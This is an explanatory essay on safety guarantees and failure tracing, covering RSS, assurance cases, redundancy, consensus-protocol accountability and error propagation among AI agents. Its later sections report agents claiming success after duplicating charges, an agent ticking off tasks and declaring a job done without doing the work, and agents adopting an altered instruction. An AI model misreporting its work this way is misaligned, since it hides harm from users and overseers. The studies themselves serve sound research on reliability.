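
### Contracts between parts

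Engineers can specify each part of a system with an assume–guarantee contract, which lists what the part may assume about its surroundings and what it must deliver if those assumptions hold. A part that receives inputs outside its assumptions has not broken its contract, whatever it does next.

Take the warehouse platform again, and suppose that it needs at least one second to come down on someone who steps under it. Its designers might write these contracts:

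| Part | May assume | Must deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Its lens is clean | A report within 0.2 seconds of a person stepping under the platform |
| Supervisor program | The sensor's reports are correct | A halt within 0.1 seconds of a report |
| Brake | The load is at most 500 kg | A full stop within 0.5 seconds of a halt |

The times add up to 0.8 seconds, so the designers guarantee that the platform will not hit anyone. Then the platform injures a worker. The supervisor may have taken half a second to send the halt, in which case its supplier has to repair the program. Or every part may have met its contract while the platform carried 700 kg, and the warehouse needs a stronger brake or a way to refuse heavy loads. Or every part may have met its contract and every listed assumption may have held, but the designers forgot to count the 0.3 seconds a halt takes to cross the network. In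 that case the true total was 1.1 seconds, and the guarantee was false from the start. Repairing the supervisor program would fix only the first of these problems.

*Argus* (2025) describes a supervisor that takes control from a car's main driving software when it detects a hazard. Its designers guarantee that the car is safe at each moment, or will be by the next video frame. The proof assumes that the car starts in a safe state and perceives its surroundings accurately. It also requires that the monitor detect every hazard on a defined list, that the handover take much less than one frame, and that the fallback controller neither stall nor hit anything ahead. If an Argus car crashed, investigators would have to check each of these conditions and whether the hazard was on the list.

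Contracts are harder to write for parts that engineers train on data. Ryan Conmy, Porter and Habli point out in *Safety engineering, role responsibility and lessons from the Uber ATG Tempe Accident* (2023) that engineers typically cannot specify or verify such parts completely, and that it can be hard to determine which element of the training led to a failure. Without a full specification, investigators may be unable to agree on whether the part broke its contract.

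### The assurance case

Manufacturers usually support a safety guarantee for a whole vehicle with an assurance case, also called a safety case, and rarely with a proof. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The argument is a tree, with the claim that the system is safe at the top, narrower supporting claims below it, and test results and analyses at the bottom. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that under UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, the writer of the case also has to define what "safe" means.

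Assurance cases are becoming a legal requirement. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles, which it expects to take effect in January 2027. Manufacturers will have to provide evidence that their system poses "no unreasonable risk" and keep monitoring it on the road, as The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported. This evidence includes a documented safety case, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposal.

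UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements with a threshold, each tied to one claim in the safety case. A warehouse could count how often the platform takes longer than 0.8 seconds to stop, even when nobody is hurt. If the count passes the threshold, engineers know which claim to re-examine, so they have done part of the tracing before any accident. However, *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) warns that a claim can be false while all its indicators look normal.

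The top claim of an assurance case is normally that the risk is low enough. A single accident does not contradict that, which weakens the argument for tracing in one respect. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) treats safety-relevant incidents as inevitable for automated vehicles in open traffic. But an accident can still contradict a narrower supporting claim, such as "the brake stops any load within half a second", and then every claim that rests on it loses support.

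The evidence in the case can also help investigators judge whether people did what they should have done. Ryan Conmy and colleagues give the example of engineers who train a car to recognise road signs on a public database of more than 100,000 images. Some of the labels are wrong, and the car misses a stop sign. The people who labelled the images never meant them for safety-critical use, so investigators should examine the engineers' decision to use that database. Standard safety analyses would probably list the missed sign as a technical cause but not record who had the duty to check the data. Ryan Conmy and colleagues propose adding such roles to the case, although they concede that nobody can document every decision that affects safety. A project at the University of York aims to produce a separate "responsibility assurance case", which would contain the argument that responsibility has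 been traced completely.

### A guarantee about blame

The best-known attempt to give driverless cars a mathematical guarantee is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driving technology. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) note that no car can guarantee zero accidents. A car surrounded by others on a highway can do nothing to stop one of them from swerving into it. RSS therefore guarantees only that the car will never be to blame for an accident.

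The simplest rule in RSS sets the safe distance for following another car. This distance is the smallest gap that prevents a collision if the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can and the rear car reacts as badly as the rules permit. Let v_r and v_f be the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to a during the response time and must then brake at b or more. The front car brakes at no more than B.

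- During the response time, the rear car travels at most v_rρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ.
- While braking, it travels at most another (v_r + aρ)² / 2b before it stops.
- The front car travels at least v_f² / 2B before it stops.

The safe gap is the rear car's total distance minus the front car's, or zero if that is negative:

d = v_rρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph). The rear car responds within half a second, accelerates at up to 2 metres per second squared in that time and then brakes at 4. The front car can brake at 8. The rear car covers 10.25 metres while responding, reaches 21 metres per second and needs another 55.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres. The safe gap is therefore about 40.4 metres, or two seconds of driving. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

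| Assumptions | Safe gap (metres) |
|---|---|
| As above | 40.4 |
| The front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 |
| The rear car needs 1 second to respond | 56.5 |
| The rear car can brake at only 3 m/s² | 58.8 |
| The rear car always brakes at 8 m/s² | 12.8 |

RSS has a similar rule for sideways distance, and a situation is dangerous only when both distances are too short. Once it becomes dangerous, each car must make a "proper response". For the rear car, this means braking at b or more after the response time is over. If every car follows these rules, no cars collide. The proof is by induction. The cars start at a safe distance. If the gap becomes too short, the proper response stops them in time, because the safe distance was calculated for that case. Once the gap is safe again, the same reasoning applies to the next dangerous situation.

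Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), an investigator of a collision finds the moment when the situation became dangerous and stayed so until the impact. A car that failed to make its proper response from that moment on is responsible. RSS therefore includes a way to trace errors, much like network protocols with "accountable safety", in which any violation makes it possible to identify at least a minimum number of rule-breakers. But the method covers only the few seconds before the impact, so it can show that a car braked too late but not who chose its brakes or software.

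Even within those seconds, RSS does not always identify who is responsible. Suppose a car follows a second car, which hides a third and is driving too close to it. If the second car gets out of the way and the first hits the third, the first car is not responsible, because RSS allowed it to assume that the car in front was keeping a safe distance. The second car broke the rules but wasn't in the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that nobody is clearly responsible in such a case.

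### What the promise leaves out

*Mathematical formula for autonomous vehicle safety developed by Intel and Mobileye* (Vision Systems Design, 2017) reported that Mobileye and its owner, Intel, announced the model with a promise that a car in a safe state could not cause an accident "no matter what action is taken by other vehicles". That promise is stronger than the mathematics supports. In the first row of the table, if the front car brakes at 9 metres per second squared rather than 8, it stops after 22.2 metres and the gap is 2.8 metres too short, so the rear car hits it at about 10 mph despite following the rules exactly.

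Mobileye can still say that its car was not to blame, because the rules also forbid the front car to brake harder than B. But the front driver may have braked for a child, and a longer gap would have let the rear car avoid the crash, so its following distance was a but-for cause. "Never causes an accident" therefore means "never breaks these rules", and whether that is a good promise depends on who chooses the numbers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set them. They also admit that highway drivers commonly keep much shorter gaps than such calculations require.

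The guarantee also covers only the car's choice of what to do, based on what it detects around it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues exclude hardware failures, software bugs and sensing mistakes, and aim to keep accidents from these causes below one per billion hours of driving. A car that mistakes a pedestrian for something harmless, as Uber's did in Tempe, could obey every rule for the scene it detects and still kill someone. Mobileye's current account of its safety method keeps this division, with a target of zero failures for driving decisions and the longest possible average time between failures for perception.

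So if an RSS car runs into the back of another, the proof allows several explanations. The other car may have braked harder than assumed, the RSS car's own brakes may have been weak, or its sensors may have mismeasured the gap. A regulator might respond by changing B, a workshop by replacing the brakes, and Mobileye by retraining its perception software. None of them can tell from the collision alone which response would make the guarantee true.

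### From RSS to standards

Later standards have adopted RSS's practice of stating assumptions about other road users, but they don't make its formulas compulsory. Standard 2846, from the engineers' association IEEE (2022), sets out a minimum set of assumptions that developers must consider in models of safe driving. Jack Weast of Intel, who gave a public presentation on RSS in 2020, chaired the working group. In 2024 the group added a guide to choosing and checking values for the assumptions, and in 2025 it amended the standard.

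The standard has the same gap as RSS. IEEE's working group excludes perception and prediction errors from the standard's scope and states that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the overall system. A company that complies fully can therefore still have to work out after a crash whether one of its assumptions was false or its sensors were wrong.

Researchers are still extending the model. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies it to driving software that does not run entirely in the car. The creators of RSS no longer rest a car's safety on rules or statistics alone. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) argue that a driverless car should fail no more often than humans do, and that its maker must also eliminate unreasonable risks and be open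 about which risks it considers reasonable.

### Valid proofs and false premises

A mathematical proof is valid whether or not anyone can trace a failure. No crash can refute the RSS rule for following distance, because the rule describes what happens if certain conditions hold. *Slow Down, Move Over* verifies the rule with a computer program that checks proofs, which makes a mistake in the reasoning very unlikely.

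A safety proof guarantees passengers' safety only if its premises are true of the car they are in. If that car has a crash the proof rules out, either the proof's reasoning was faulty or a premise was false for that car on that day. Checking the proof eliminates the first explanation, so formal verification makes the error easier to trace, but someone still has to find the false premise. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) derives monitors from its proof to measure whether simulated cars behave as the model assumes, and uses counterexamples to revise the model.

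Verifying one component also does not verify the whole system. *Safe-ROS* (2025) describes a robot with a separate safety component, which its designers proved to meet its requirements. They acknowledge that they have not shown how the safety of the whole robot follows from this. For instance, the component can stop the robot, but stopping in a hazardous place is not safe. If someone were hurt that way, the proof would still be valid, and the mistake would be the assumption that stopping is safe.

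The objection does refute a stronger claim, that a guarantee can be true only if people can trace failures. If every premise of the guarantee holds, the system is safe even if it keeps no records.

### Two channels with one cause

Redundancy seems to offer protection even if nobody knows why a part failed, because another part takes over. BMW's Personal Pilot, which drives a car on its own in some conditions, works partly like this. It calculates safety limits separately from each type of sensor and switches to a safe fallback path if the car breaks two or more of those limits. In Tempe, Volvo's own braking system might have saved Herzberg in the same way.

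How much redundancy helps depends on whether the parts fail independently. Suppose a car has two channels for detecting obstacles, and each fails once in every 10,000 times the car needs it. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together once in 100 million times (1/10,000 × 1/10,000). Now suppose that 1 percent of each channel's failures have a common cause, such as a shared power supply or a type of fog that defeats both. These failures alone disable both channels once in a million times (1/100 × 1/10,000), so joint failure is about 100 times more likely than if all failures were independent.

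Improving the channels makes the calculation even less accurate. If each fails only once in 100,000 occasions but the common share stays at 1 percent, the designers expect a joint failure once in 10 billion occasions. The real figure is about once in 10 million, or 1,000 times as often. To do better, they have to find and remove the common cause.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow for some dependence by assuming that the chance of two sensing systems failing together is at most c times what it would be if they failed independently. With three systems that decide by majority, each with a probability p of missing a danger and the same probability of reporting a false one, the chance of a dangerous mistake is at most 6cp². If c is 1 and p is one in 100,000 per hour, this is below their target of one in a billion. They conclude that about 100,000 hours of data are enough, since engineers can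 test each system separately. But separate tests don't measure c, and if 1 percent of each system's failures are shared with another, c is about 1,000 and the limit rises to 600 times the target.

They give reasons to expect a small c. Bad weather, for example, affects cameras but not radar. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but it tends to make cameras miss objects and lidar report nonexistent ones. Mobileye is less cautious in its public account, and multiplies the failure probabilities of its two perception subsystems. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) shows how such reasoning can go wrong. Its reference design for a driverless car had enough sensors to meet every requirement for the car as a whole, but failed six checks on particular directions. It fell furthest short in measuring the speed of objects ahead when the radars failed in urban fog.

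Engineers can detect part of the problem by counting failures, without tracing them. If two channels fail independently, then in 100 failures of one, the other should almost never fail at the same moment, so even one coincidence would be suspicious. But engineers would need about a million occasions to collect those 100 failures, and the coincidence would not show what the channels had in common.

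Redundancy can also hide errors. If one channel has stopped working and nobody notices, the car keeps driving normally, but its chance of missing an obstacle is one in 10,000 instead of one in 100 million. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), which describes the BMW system, requires each channel to meet its original safety standard despite the redundancy. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that the logic for switching between channels can fail. So redundancy protects people on the day of a failure without any diagnosis, but somebody still has to know the condition of each channel.

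### How many miles are enough?

Statistical evidence is the strongest objection to the argument that safety depends on tracing errors. If a fleet has driven far enough with few enough deaths, people have good evidence that it is safe, even if they don't know what caused any of its errors.

If a fleet's true rate is r deaths per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without a death is about e^(−rn). To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below r, this chance must be at most 5 percent, so rn must be at least 3. For a target of one death per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for American drivers, the fleet must drive 300 million miles without a death. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a 2016 estimate by Kalra and Paddock, of the RAND Corporation, that such demonstrations could take from tens of millions to hundreds of billions of miles.

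Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set a much stricter target. They put the human rate at one death per million hours of driving and argue that society will expect machines to be 1,000 times safer. Testing this would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles. A shorter test could easily mislead, because a car ten times more dangerous than the target would have about a 37 percent chance of completing 100 million hours without an accident.

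The more modest target is now within reach. Robotaxi fleets in China and the United States had about 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures reported by The Korea Herald. If each drove 100 miles a day, together they would cover 300 million miles in just over a year. But several companies run these vehicles, and one company's miles are poor evidence of how safe another's software is.

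Suppose one fleet does reach 300 million miles, and then one of its cars kills someone for reasons nobody can explain. The company can still make a statistical case for safety, but it needs more miles to support the same claim. With one death in 300 million miles, it can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 1.6 deaths per 100 million miles. To be equally confident that the rate is below one, it needs about 474 million miles in total, or 174 million more without another death.

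Evidence from miles driven applies only while the system stays the same. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that any change to the software, even to one line of code, creates a new system that needs new evidence. That is too strict for a change to the radio display, but engineers can't say a change is harmless unless they know what the old version's safety depended on. After an unexplained death, they don't fully know this. If the company leaves the software alone, its evidence still applies, but the defect probably remains. If it updates the software, it can't show that the update removed the defect, and it has weaker grounds for counting the old miles as evidence about the new version.

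A company that has traced the failure can recreate the conditions that led to the death, run the new version through thousands of variations of them, and argue that the rest of the software is unchanged. This argument may be mistaken, but it doesn't require another 300 million miles of driving. The company can also test the new version's perception on old recordings, since what the sensors detect depends little on how the car drives. It can't test driving decisions this way, because other drivers would have reacted differently to a different manoeuvre.

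Statistical evidence can support a safety guarantee without anyone knowing what caused the errors, as long as the software and its surroundings stay the same. But companies update driving software and expand to new cities, so in practice they need some knowledge of the causes to apply earlier evidence to the new conditions.

### The claim that survives

After a failure has contradicted a safety guarantee, nobody can justifiably repeat the guarantee until they have traced the failure far enough to repair every premise it puts in doubt. Safety itself does not depend on tracing in every case.

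This does not always require identifying a single cause. If investigators of the platform accident can narrow the cause to the supervisor program or the brake, the warehouse can replace both without learning which one failed. It can also avoid the investigation by fencing off the platform and cutting its power whenever someone opens the gate. But that is a new guarantee with new premises, and it means people can no longer work beside the platform. For a driverless car, the equivalent might be a speed limit so low that nobody would want to ride in it.

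People also don't always have to trace the failure to a decision. If the platform was carrying 700 kg, a device that rejects heavy loads restores the guarantee, no matter who loaded the platform. But the decision affects whether the designers should doubt the guarantee's other premises. If a manager switched to heavier pallets without telling the designers, the same manager may also have changed the lighting that the sensor relies on or the network that carries the halt. If a worker overloaded the platform once by mistake, the designers have less reason to doubt the other premises. To tell these cases apart, they have to find out why the load was 700 kg.

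## How do untraced errors make a system inconsistent?

The best evidence that tracing errors and keeping a system consistent are linked comes from computers that must agree on one shared record. Suppose four computers in the warehouse keep a numbered list of which robot may enter which aisle, and the robots act on that list. If robot A reads that entry 12 assigns aisle 5 to A, while robot B reads that the same entry assigns it to B, both robots will enter the aisle.

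Such computers follow a consensus protocol, a set of rules for exchanging messages and votes. In this field, safety means consistency. Any two copies of the list that robots receive, even at different times, must be identical, or one must be the beginning of the other. A protocol guarantees this only if the number of faulty machines stays within a certain limit. Faulty machines may do anything, including sending different votes to different robots.

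*Accountable Safety Implies Finality* (Neu, Tas and Tse, 2023) studies a stronger property called accountable safety. If robots ever receive conflicting lists, an algorithm that examines the votes behind those lists must identify at least a set number of rule-breakers and never flag a machine that followed the rules.

### Two machines that voted twice

Suppose each of four machines may sign only one vote per entry, and a robot accepts an entry once it holds three signed votes for it. Robot A holds three votes that give it aisle 5, and robot B holds three that give the same aisle to B. The six votes came from four machines, so at least two voted twice, and anyone who compares the signatures can identify them.

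The same arithmetic works for larger groups. With 3f + 1 machines and 2f + 1 votes for each entry, two conflicting entries share at least 2(2f + 1) − (3f + 1) = f + 1 voters. A conflict therefore requires at least f + 1 machines to break the rules, so the list stays consistent as long as no more than f machines are faulty.

Neu and colleagues prove that if a consensus protocol, whatever its design, can always identify f + 1 rule-breakers when messages arrive instantly, then f faulty machines cannot make its record inconsistent, even when the network delays messages for an unknown time.

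The proof for four machines and f = 1 starts by supposing the opposite. Some protocol identifies two rule-breakers after any conflict on an instant network, yet machine 4 can cause a conflict by itself when the network is slow. Compare four situations:

| Situation | Network | Rule-followers | Behaviour of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Slow | 1, 2 and 3 | Machine 4 causes a conflict |
| 1 | Instant | 1 | Machine 4 acts as in situation 0; 2 and 3 pretend that messages are late |
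| 2 | Instant | 2 | Machine 4 acts as in situation 0; 1 and 3 pretend that messages are late |
| 3 | Instant | 3 | Machine 4 acts as in situation 0; 1 and 2 pretend that messages are late |

The robots receive the same messages in all four situations, so they get conflicting lists in each, and the algorithm cannot tell the situations apart. On an instant network it has to name two machines, and at least one of them must be machine 1, 2 or 3. But each of those three follows the rules in one of the instant situations, where accusing it would be false. Accountable safety rules out false accusations, so no such protocol exists.

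According to the theorem, any protocol that guarantees investigators can name culprits is also consistent, but some protocols stay consistent under delays without offering that guarantee. If more machines fail in these protocols than the designers allowed for, the record splits and nobody can prove which machines to remove before restarting.

### Protocol forensics

Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *BFT Protocol Forensics*, examined what investigators can prove after a record has split. They compared versions of two well-known protocols, PBFT and HotStuff, and found that small details with no effect on safety or speed decide the matter. For four machines, two of them faulty, their results are:

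| Version | Rule-breakers identified | Honest machines whose messages investigators need |
|---|---|---|
| PBFT with digital signatures | 2 | 1 |
| PBFT with shared-key codes | 0 | No number is enough |
| HotStuff, votes include a round number | 2 | 1 |
| HotStuff, votes include a digital fingerprint | 2 | 2 |
| HotStuff, votes include neither | 1 | 2 |

Shared-key authentication codes let a receiver check who sent a message, but not prove it to anyone else, because the receiver has the same key and could have made the code itself. Investigators could therefore see the same messages whichever of two groups of machines was guilty.

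In HotStuff, a machine may change its vote in a later round if it has seen a certificate showing that enough other machines voted for something else in the meantime. Investigators use the extra round number to identify which certificate the vote relied on. Without it, they could mistake a dishonest change of vote for an honest one.

Designers also have to choose between identifying more rule-breakers and tolerating more breakdowns. If the list must keep growing while one of the four machines is off, three votes must be enough. Two sets of three voters may have only two machines in common, so a conflict may expose only two double voters. Requiring all four votes would expose four double voters after a conflict, but then one broken machine would stop the warehouse. In general, a protocol for n machines that keeps working with k of them faulty can guarantee to identify at most n − 2k rule-breakers.

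The choice is starker when machines can leave and rejoin the system. Suppose a broken cable splits the four computers into two pairs. If each pair must keep working in case the other is switched off, the list splits into two versions even though every machine followed the rules, so no machine can be held responsible. Neu, Tas and Tse (2021) prove in *The Availability-Accountability Dilemma and its Resolution via Accountability Gadgets* that no single record can be both accountable and always available under such conditions. They propose a record that keeps growing, with a checkpointed part that grows more slowly but is accountable. A coffee shop might accept payments from the fast record and risk a reversal, while a car dealer might wait for the checkpoint.

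Tracing a halt is harder than tracing a conflict, because a missing message may have been lost rather than withheld. Lewis-Pye, Neu and colleagues note in *Accountable Liveness* (2025) that designers can add accountable safety to any protocol built to withstand temporary delays. But such protocols can prove who caused a halt only if fewer than half the machines are faulty and the network is reliable more than half the time.

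### Building on a wrong value

AI agents and robots usually work from messages sent by other agents. They seldom vote on what is true, so one wrong value can end up in everything that follows.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tested this with six common frameworks for building groups of agents. They altered the first agent's instructions to include a plausible but outdated notice about a data source being moved. In five of the six frameworks, every agent came to rely on the notice, even in groups where some agents were assigned to review the work.

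In their model, repetition makes an agent more likely to adopt an error. If one message persuades an agent with probability β, and k colleagues repeat the error, the agent adopts it in that round with probability 1 − (1 − β)ᵏ. For groups in which all agents talk to one another, the best fit to the data was β = 0.37. At that value, one colleague persuades an agent 37 percent of the time and three do so 75 percent of the time, even if all three got the notice from the same source and so offer no more evidence than one.

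A consensus protocol would not detect a problem in such a group, because its members agree with each other, even though their shared assumption is inconsistent with where the data really is. The inconsistency also takes more work to remove as time passes. When Xie and colleagues intervened at the second step, the agents had produced one round of work based on the error, compared with an average of 3.9 rounds at the sixth step. The increase largely reflects elapsed time, but somebody has to find and redo all of that work.

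Many errors fade before they do much harm, though. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, fed false information into six agent workflows that answered questions. Accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points when all the agents received it, but by only about 2 to 4 points when one agent did. Xie and colleagues got different results partly because they put the error into an agent's standing instructions, which the agent had little reason to doubt, and counted the agents that relied on the error rather than the wrong final answers.

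Yu and colleagues also tested whether it matters which agent people repair. They disabled some agents' functions, which cut accuracy from 32 to 17 percent, and then allowed only one agent to be repaired. Repairing the agent whose work had deteriorated most, not counting deterioration inherited from earlier agents, brought accuracy back to 31 percent. Repairing the agent with the largest visible change worked less well.

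### Trying again in a changed world

An agent that gets no answer to a request has to decide whether to send it again. If the service carried out the request and only the answer was lost, a retry repeats the action. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models on tasks such as billing customers and sending emails, using simulated services that sometimes failed. The strongest models usually checked what had happened before they tried again, with very different results depending on the failure:

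| Fate of the first request | Test runs with a duplicate action |
|---|---|
| The service carried it out, but the answer was lost | 0.5% |
| It was still on its way when the agent gave up waiting | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

Across all the models, agents reported success in 90 percent of the runs where they had duplicated something. If the duplicate is a charge, the billing service then has a record of two charges, but the agent reports only one.

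Li proves that checking alone cannot solve the problem of late requests, with an argument much like the one about the four machines. Suppose that in one situation the network has lost a request for good, and in another it will deliver the request in two hours. For those two hours, the agent observes the same things in both. If it would resend a lost request within an hour, it will also resend the late one, and the customer will pay twice. Waiting longer helps only if the agent knows the maximum delay. When delays ranged up to two hours, waiting an hour before checking still left duplicates in 16 percent of runs.

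A better solution is an idempotency key, a label that the agent attaches to a request and reuses for every retry. The service carries out only one request per label. When every service accepted such keys, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28 to 4 percent. The key links the original request and its retry to the same decision. This is a small amount of tracing done in advance, and it works without anyone diagnosing the network failure.

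In robots, the wording of a command can often prevent the problem. If the warehouse platform gets "move down 40 cm" twice, it moves 80 cm, but if it gets "move to 60 cm above the floor" twice, the second command has no effect.

Where neither remedy is available, a program can at least record that it doesn't know whether an action succeeded. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a test that stopped a program just after it had asked to merge a change into shared code, before it had recorded the result. When restarted, an ordinary version requested the merge again and reported success. A more careful version had recorded its intention before making the request. When it restarted and found no result recorded, it stopped and alerted a person.

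Jarmak also recounts a developer's report of an agent that took over from a failed run that had changed nothing. The agent found a task list with most items ticked and a workspace with no unfinished changes, so it ticked the remaining items and declared the job done without changing anything either.

### Repairs that only treat the symptom

A repair can remove a visible failure and still leave two parts of the system built on different assumptions. Uber's one-second braking delay, for example, dealt with the effects of false alarms but left the software relying partly on an operator who got no alert.

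In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for similar effects in coding agents. They paused each agent partway through a task and resumed it twice from that point, once with nothing changed and once after a change such as a colleague's edit. All 17 systems did worse after the change. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, fell from 67 to 25 percent. Part of the drop reflects stricter marking, since the changed runs could add requirements such as preserving the colleague's work.

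In one of these runs, a colleague had added a function that controlled when the program could combine certain database operations. The agent used the function at first, then deleted it while fixing the original bug. All 39 original tests passed, and only a separate check showed that the function was missing. Any code the colleague later wrote that relied on the function would fail, and the error would appear to be in the new code.

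### One stale description

Suppose three agents program the warehouse platform. A planner decides how far the platform should move, a coder writes the program that sends the command, and a checker tests the program in a simulation. All three use a written description of the controls, which gives distances in centimetres. The supplier then updates the platform to take distances in millimetres, and nobody changes the description. The table shows what happens to a move of 40 cm.

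| Stage | Planner asks for | Program sends | Platform moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 40 | 40 | 40 cm |
| After the update | 40 | 40 | 4 cm |
| The coder multiplies all distances by ten | 40 | 400 | 40 cm |
| Someone corrects the description | 400 | 4,000 | 4 m, if nothing stops it |

After the update, the checker still approves the program because its simulation uses the same outdated description, so its approval is not an independent check. When a supervisor complains that the platform stops short, the coder multiplies by ten and the checker adjusts its simulation to match. The platform now works and the tests pass, but the planner assumes centimetres while the checker assumes millimetres.

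Months later, someone corrects the outdated description. The correction is right, but it makes the platform dangerous because the program still multiplies to compensate for the old error. If the team had traced the first failure to the description, it would have fixed the description then, and the program would not have needed the multiplication.

Coding agents already make mistakes like this. In a case from *CooperBench* (2026), one agent told another that it had changed a function to accept several files instead of one. The second agent replied that it would keep using the version it could see. The combined program failed because it treated a list of files as a single name. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes an agent that unknowingly continued with the wrong test data after another agent replaced the file.

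How often this happens is less clear. Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, changed functions in Django, a widely used web framework, while an agent was writing code that called the old versions. In 105 of 108 runs, the two changes passed their tests separately but failed together, usually after the software had merged them without reporting a conflict. With a short message describing the change, 89 of the 108 runs succeeded.

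But they had designed those tasks to cause trouble. In 834 runs based on pairs of real changes to Django, they found only one such failure. Developers had already reviewed the real changes and probably made them compatible, so the figure is weak evidence of how often agents' work conflicts before anyone reviews it.

### When nobody broke a rule

The comparison with consensus protocols does not extend to what counts as a violation. A protocol defines correct conduct exactly, so two signed votes for the same entry prove that a machine broke the rules. In the platform example, however, the planner, the coder and the checker all followed their instructions.

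Xia and colleagues give a simpler example. One programmer speeds up a shop's software by storing prices in temporary memory, and makes the existing update function clear the stored price whenever a price changes. Another programmer, who hasn't seen this change, adds a function that updates many prices at once in the main database. Each change is correct by itself, but together they leave the shop showing the stored price of 100 after the real price has dropped to 80. An investigator can identify the two decisions that conflict, but neither programmer broke a rule that existed at the time.

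Engineers cannot fully specify trained parts, which makes this harder still. A perception program that mistakes a pedestrian for a bicycle has made an error, but it has not broken a rule as a double voter has. Agreement among the computers is no substitute for such a rule. If a faulty sensor reports that aisle 5 is empty, all four computers can follow their protocol perfectly and still record the same false information.

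Engineers can bring agents closer to the conditions of a protocol by giving them more detailed specifications. *The Specification Gap* (2026) compared two ways of helping coding agents whose work did not fit together. Reports on where the parts conflicted helped explain the failure but did not improve the repair. A full specification, which included details such as how to store the data, restored performance to the level of a single agent. This is evidence against relying on diagnosis alone, but somebody still has to know which details a specification needs, and tracing a failure is one way to find out.

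### Restoring consistency without blame

People can also repair an inconsistency without deciding who or what was at fault. In a rollback, they return the parts to a saved state from before the trouble began. In reconciliation, they compare the parts with one another and with the outside world, then choose which version to keep. The warehouse could restore the platform's software, the description and the coder's program to the day before the supplier's update, and all three would use centimetres again.

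To choose that day, the team has to know roughly when the error entered the system. If it goes back only to last week, it restores the multiplication by ten too. The team also has to stop the supplier's update from installing itself again. Similarly, if the computers return to an earlier entry in the list of aisles but keep the two machines that voted twice, those machines can split the list again. Lewis-Pye and colleagues describe a recovery procedure that uses the proof of guilt to remove such machines before restarting.

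A rollback cannot undo everything outside the system. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it, because the customer still paid twice. Compensating for an action also doesn't guarantee that everything else is correct. In another run that Huang and colleagues examined, a cancellation arrived after the agent's action had taken effect. The agent successfully compensated for the action, but its workspace still failed the checks.

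People can reconcile the parts of a system only if they know what each part assumes. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) distinguishes between changes that software can combine mechanically, changes that depend on a shared interface, and changes that contradict each other. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) argues that tools for groups of agents must therefore reconcile the meaning of changes as well as their text, and retest the merged result.

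Rolling back can also make the error harder to trace. Jarmak warns that if people delete a failed agent's workspace and try again, they lose evidence of why it failed and may repeat an action without knowing what the first attempt did. The warehouse should therefore copy the program, the description and the platform's settings before it restores the old versions.

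## What must be recorded, and what can a record prove?

Copies of a failed system's programs and settings show what state it ended up in, but seldom how it got there. For that, investigators need a trace, the ordered record of what a system received, decided and did. Suppose they want to know why the supervisor program never halted the warehouse platform. Each gap in the trace allows a different mistake:

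| Missing from the trace | Possible mistake |
|---|---|
| Inputs as the program received them | The sensor sent its report on time, so investigators blame the supervisor, although the report reached it two seconds late |
| Versions of the software, models and settings | Investigators test the current program, which the supplier has since repaired |
| The action chosen, including no action | A supervisor that considered a halt and rejected it looks the same as one that had crashed |
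| Who authorised the action | Investigators blame the wrong user of a shared account |
| The order of events | A command that came too late looks like a cause |

Timestamps alone may give the wrong order, because clocks differ. If robot A sends its command 20 milliseconds before robot B does, but A's clock is 50 milliseconds ahead of B's, B's command will appear to come first. It is safer for each message to list the earlier messages it responds to.

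An entry can also accurately record a system's mistake about the world. When Uber's software classified Elaine Herzberg as a bicycle, the data correctly showed that classification. Such an entry is good evidence of the software's error, but investigators need other evidence to know what was on the road.

### The robot and the vase

*Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures* (Kacianka, Kelbert and Pretschner, 2016) describes a cleaning robot left alone for an hour in a room with a vase. The vase breaks, and the robot's log records only when its bumper touched something. An expert might know that the robot meets a wall about every 30 seconds when crossing the room and every 5 seconds when turning. A contact after 15 seconds therefore suggests that it hit something unexpected. That could have been the vase, or a cat that took fright and knocked the vase over.

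A record of the robot's position every five seconds might have answered the question, but the robot's designers may not have expected anyone to need it. Kacianka and colleagues want records to be sound (everything in them happened), complete (everything that belongs in them is there), and tamper-proof, and they want recording not to slow the system down. They concede that nobody can list every relevant event in advance, and that a log captures only the kinds of event its designers expected.

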